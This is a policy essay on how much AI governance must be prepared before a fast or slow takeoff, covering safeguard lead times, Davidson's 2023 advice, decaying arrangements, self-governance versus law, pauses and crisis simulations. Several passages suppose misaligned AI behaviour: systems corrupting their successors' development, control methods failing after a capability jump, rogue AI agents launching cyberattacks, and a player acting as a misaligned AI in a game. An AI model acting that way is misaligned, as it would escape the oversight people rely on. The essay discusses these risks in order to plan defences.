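Forethought argues that people can safely postpone work that later AI will do far better, such as manually searching for new drugs, but not treaties, new institutions or changes of leadership, which take months or years. A company could similarly leave the final tuning of its AI reviewers until later, and sign contracts with evaluators and train directors now. Clymer and colleagues recommend strengthening controls step by step as automation increases, which wastes less effort than building everything at once.

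### Why a fast takeoff moves the work earlier

Some researchers argue that governance would matter even in a takeoff that ended before any government or company responded, but that nearly all of the useful work would have to happen beforehand.

How much earlier governance must be in place depends partly on how hard alignment is, that is, making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. If ordinary training produces well-aligned systems by default, governance early in a slow takeoff would consist mainly of rules to help people and AI systems cooperate, and capable systems might later improve or replace those rules. If alignment needs special methods that a careless company could skip, the main task is to make sure developers use them on every early system, so standards and monitoring would have to exist before the first one. If only a mathematical proof of safety will do, almost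 every early attempt to build such systems would be dangerous, and someone would have to prevent it. That would require strict monitoring or limits on computing power before a fast takeoff, though in a slow one there would be some chance of policing the technology as it developed.

As speed or difficulty increases, more of the useful work comes before the takeoff. Measures such as tracking computing power and capabilities, improving security, and establishing norms of care help in most of these cases. But early work may not be enough, since a norm adopted in 2026 could still fail in the last two weeks of a takeoff.

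A critic of this argument could object that alignment is probably harder in a fast takeoff, which also leaves less time for safety research. Many pessimists expect a sudden jump in general ability, after which the methods that controlled weaker systems stop working. AI systems good enough to help with alignment might also appear only after the jump, too late to be used safely.

This correlation could raise or lower the value of preparation. If harder alignment made the company's safeguards half as effective in a three-month window, readiness there would be worth 3 units instead of 6, and the "mostly fast" total would fall from 3.9 to 2.7. If the safeguards still worked and there was twice as much harm to prevent, the total would rise to 6.3. The correlation more clearly affects which safeguards to choose. AI reviewers are useful only if people can trust them, while stop authority and an automatic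 halt can help even when nobody knows how to make the next model safe.

### Davidson's advice to Anthropic in 2023

In his September 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson proposed that a company should have its protective measures ready by the time it sees either of two warning signs, and should pause if they aren't.

One sign was that AI had doubled the pace of software progress, so that a company made as much progress in under 18 months as it would have made in three years at the 2020 to 2023 rate. The other was that AI systems could complete a wide range of difficult research tasks on their own. Davidson included this second sign in case a single new model caused a sudden acceleration that past measurements couldn't predict. If the evidence was ambiguous, the company would give the new model to a small fraction of staff and measure how much more they got done.

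Besides the speed limits and the commitment to spend AI labour on safety, the measures included three that would take a long time to build:

- A respected outside body, acting in the public interest, would have to approve very high-stakes decisions.
- Security would have to withstand attacks by states.
- Alignment, isolation and monitoring would together have to prevent AI systems from corrupting the development of their successors.

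Davidson wanted outside approval partly because competitors can't see each other's software progress. A company might rush ahead just because it suspected a rival of doing so. If it knew the rival also needed approval, it would have less reason to rush. He also thought no private company had the right to decide whether the world would move to superintelligence in one year or ten.

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its own acceleration threshold. More than three years had passed since the talk, enough time to build a safeguard with a two-year lead time. By then the company was measuring its progress in detail and had outside evaluators in its offices, but no outside body had the power Davidson described. Anthropic couldn't have created that power for the whole industry by itself, so this part of the advice depended on governments or competitors. Anthropic also chose a weaker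 response to its threshold, mainly preparation and disclosure.

In a fast takeoff, a company could meet Davidson's numerical test too late. If software doubled every four months before the takeoff, three years' worth of progress is nine doublings. In the 17.5-month case, the company wouldn't meet the test until about month 17, with roughly one doubling left. The second warning sign might appear sooner, but only if the company still had research tasks hard enough to test its models.

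### Preparations that go to waste

A company that prepares may not end up leading. If it has a 30% chance of leading, and its preparation is useless otherwise, an expected value of 3.05 falls to about 0.9. This is probably too pessimistic, because a company in second place also has models that thieves would want and staff who may notice something dangerous. Several companies might also reach the same stage together. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes simulation games in which this often happened. A company can make its preparation more likely to be useful by publishing its procedures for others to copy, though it would have to leave out details that help attackers.

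Arrangements also lose value before anyone needs them. People leave, tools stop working with new models, and executives get tired of paying for a team with no emergency to handle. OpenAI's Superalignment team was promised computing power for four years but lasted about ten months. If an arrangement loses 30% of its value each year and the takeoff starts in two years, just under half its value remains. Allowing for both problems reduces the original 3.05 to about 0.45.

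Regular drills slow this decay, but they take up staff time every quarter. A commitment also tends to last longer if someone outside the company, such as an attorney general, can enforce it.

Some agreements are possible only early on, so decay is not always a reason to wait. Forethought gives the example of two countries racing to build superintelligence. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, so both could gain by agreeing in advance to share. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to sign. Similarly, while suspension seems remote, a chief executive may accept a committee that can suspend him, but he may fight the same proposal a month before he expects to control superhuman AI.

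### Whether self-governance displaces law

A well-run internal system could make things worse by persuading legislators that they needn't act. Companies could point to their committees and evaluators whenever someone proposed a binding rule. The public would then depend on promises that companies can change, and careless competitors would face no binding rules.

How serious this objection is depends on how much more a law would achieve than one company's preparation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good law is worth 20 units in a 36-month window, 12 in a 12-month window and nothing in a shorter one. With mixed expectations, the law's expected value is 11.2 units. Preparation by a company with a 30% chance of leading is worth about 0.9. The company would therefore do more harm than good if its example reduced the chance of such a law by more than about 8 percentage points.

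In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, technology firms generally emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. A government that believed such assurances might delay legislation without getting the safety work it expected.

In California, by contrast, legislators could regulate more easily because developers had already tried publishing frontier safety policies voluntarily. SB 53 then required large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. But the law left much of the content to the companies, so the voluntary policies may have shaped the law in a way that suited them.

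Arrangements that give outsiders information or power are less likely to take the place of laws than ones that only reassure them. For instance, a daily feed of progress figures would give officials evidence for deciding whether to regulate. A company could also name the parts of its system that it wants legislators to make compulsory, and promise not to cite that system as an argument against such laws. It would be easy to check whether its lobbyists kept the promise.

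Public institutions also need time to prepare. The think tank IFP recommends that Congress require incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research. It also recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If legislators wait to see whether companies govern themselves well, these measures might not be ready for a 12-month window.

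### Making the window longer

A company can also slow its research to lengthen the window. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts strategies by how much time political support could provide. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years for safety work, and the US government might secure one to three. A leading company acting alone could use its lead of two to nine months for this work. With almost no support, a small team inside the company would do what it could with limited computing power.

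A company that used a nine-month lead to slow down could extend a three-month window to 12 months. Doing this whenever the window was three months would reduce the value of advance preparation in the "mostly fast" column from 3.9 to 3.1, because the company could build more safeguards during the takeoff. Slowing down could still make the outcome much better, since the table measures only the difference between being ready and not being ready. But few companies are likely to have a nine-month lead.

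Slowing down also requires some preparation. A company that hasn't decided who can order a stop, written instructions for each team, and set up a ledger to check that work has stopped could spend much of its lead arguing about how to pause.

The value of a company's lead depends on when the company uses it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay reconstructing OpenAI's strategy, argues that time during a takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems, governments can respond to dangers they can see, and people can learn to live with the technology. One reader guessed that time during a takeoff is worth ten times as much for alignment research. The essay doesn't fully endorse the overall argument, which would also justify developing AI sooner in the hope of a slower takeoff later.

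Executives can choose to run the loop below full speed within their own company, even though they can't choose the value of r. They can decide how many chips go to research and how long to wait before using each model to help build the next. Another reader objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff because its speed depends mostly on the technology. That is largely true of the industry as a whole, but each company still controls these two decisions.

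A pause can also make later progress more abrupt if the company keeps buying chips or saving up untested ideas in the meantime. Restarting in stages would reduce this risk, but it might let competitors catch up.

Longer delays require government action. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended scenario, decisive action by the US and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests limiting technological and economic growth to about five times the 2023 level, or forbidding any country or company to start an intelligence explosion unless another had already begun or most nations agreed. Countries could also agree to call a constitutional convention once AI reached a set level of capability. All of these agreements need a way to detect cheating, which is another reason for companies to keep accurate records of their computing jobs before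 any treaty exists.

### What tabletop exercises have shown

Since nobody has been through a takeoff, researchers have tried to learn about one from tabletop exercises, in which people play executives, officials or even AI systems. The longest record comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a game described by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Its three lead facilitators reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. In these games, government policy was usually slow and reactive. Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when governments imposed it, and even then deception was common. Players also often stole model weights or algorithmic secrets, which supports starting early on security.

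The research organisation RAND has simulated shorter crises on a larger scale. Girven reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one scenario, in which participants acted as senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Across four runs, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system. They thought existing capabilities would be inadequate, and wanted rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan to be in place before the crisis. An AI company could help with the analysis by keeping logs that investigators can use to determine quickly whether its own agents were responsible.

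*Responding to the Unknown*, from the security think tank IST, includes a scenario closer to a company's problem. Participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company. A real takeoff would probably begin with similarly unclear evidence, so exercises are too easy if participants know about the danger from the start.

These exercises are weak evidence about what would happen. The designers choose the rules, and players may behave more recklessly or more nobly than they would with real jobs and money at stake. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing a misaligned AI in a game that assumed a very fast takeoff. He notes that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. The exercises are better at exposing missing powers, slow procedures and misunderstandings, which an organisation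 can then fix.

METR's exercise showed delays of this kind. Kwa sketched a future METR project that needed about eight hours of agents' work but took 42 days. An AI company's review of the findings before publication took 14 of those days. A company might save most of that time by agreeing beforehand what it could ask METR to remove and by reviewing drafts as METR wrote them.

Exercises can also miss the shortest windows. Each 30-minute round of Adler's game covered a few months, so a two-week crisis would have fit within a single round. METR used 15-minute turns that each covered half a day. At that pace, a company could rehearse a two-week window in seven hours, with its real directors, engineers and telephone lists.
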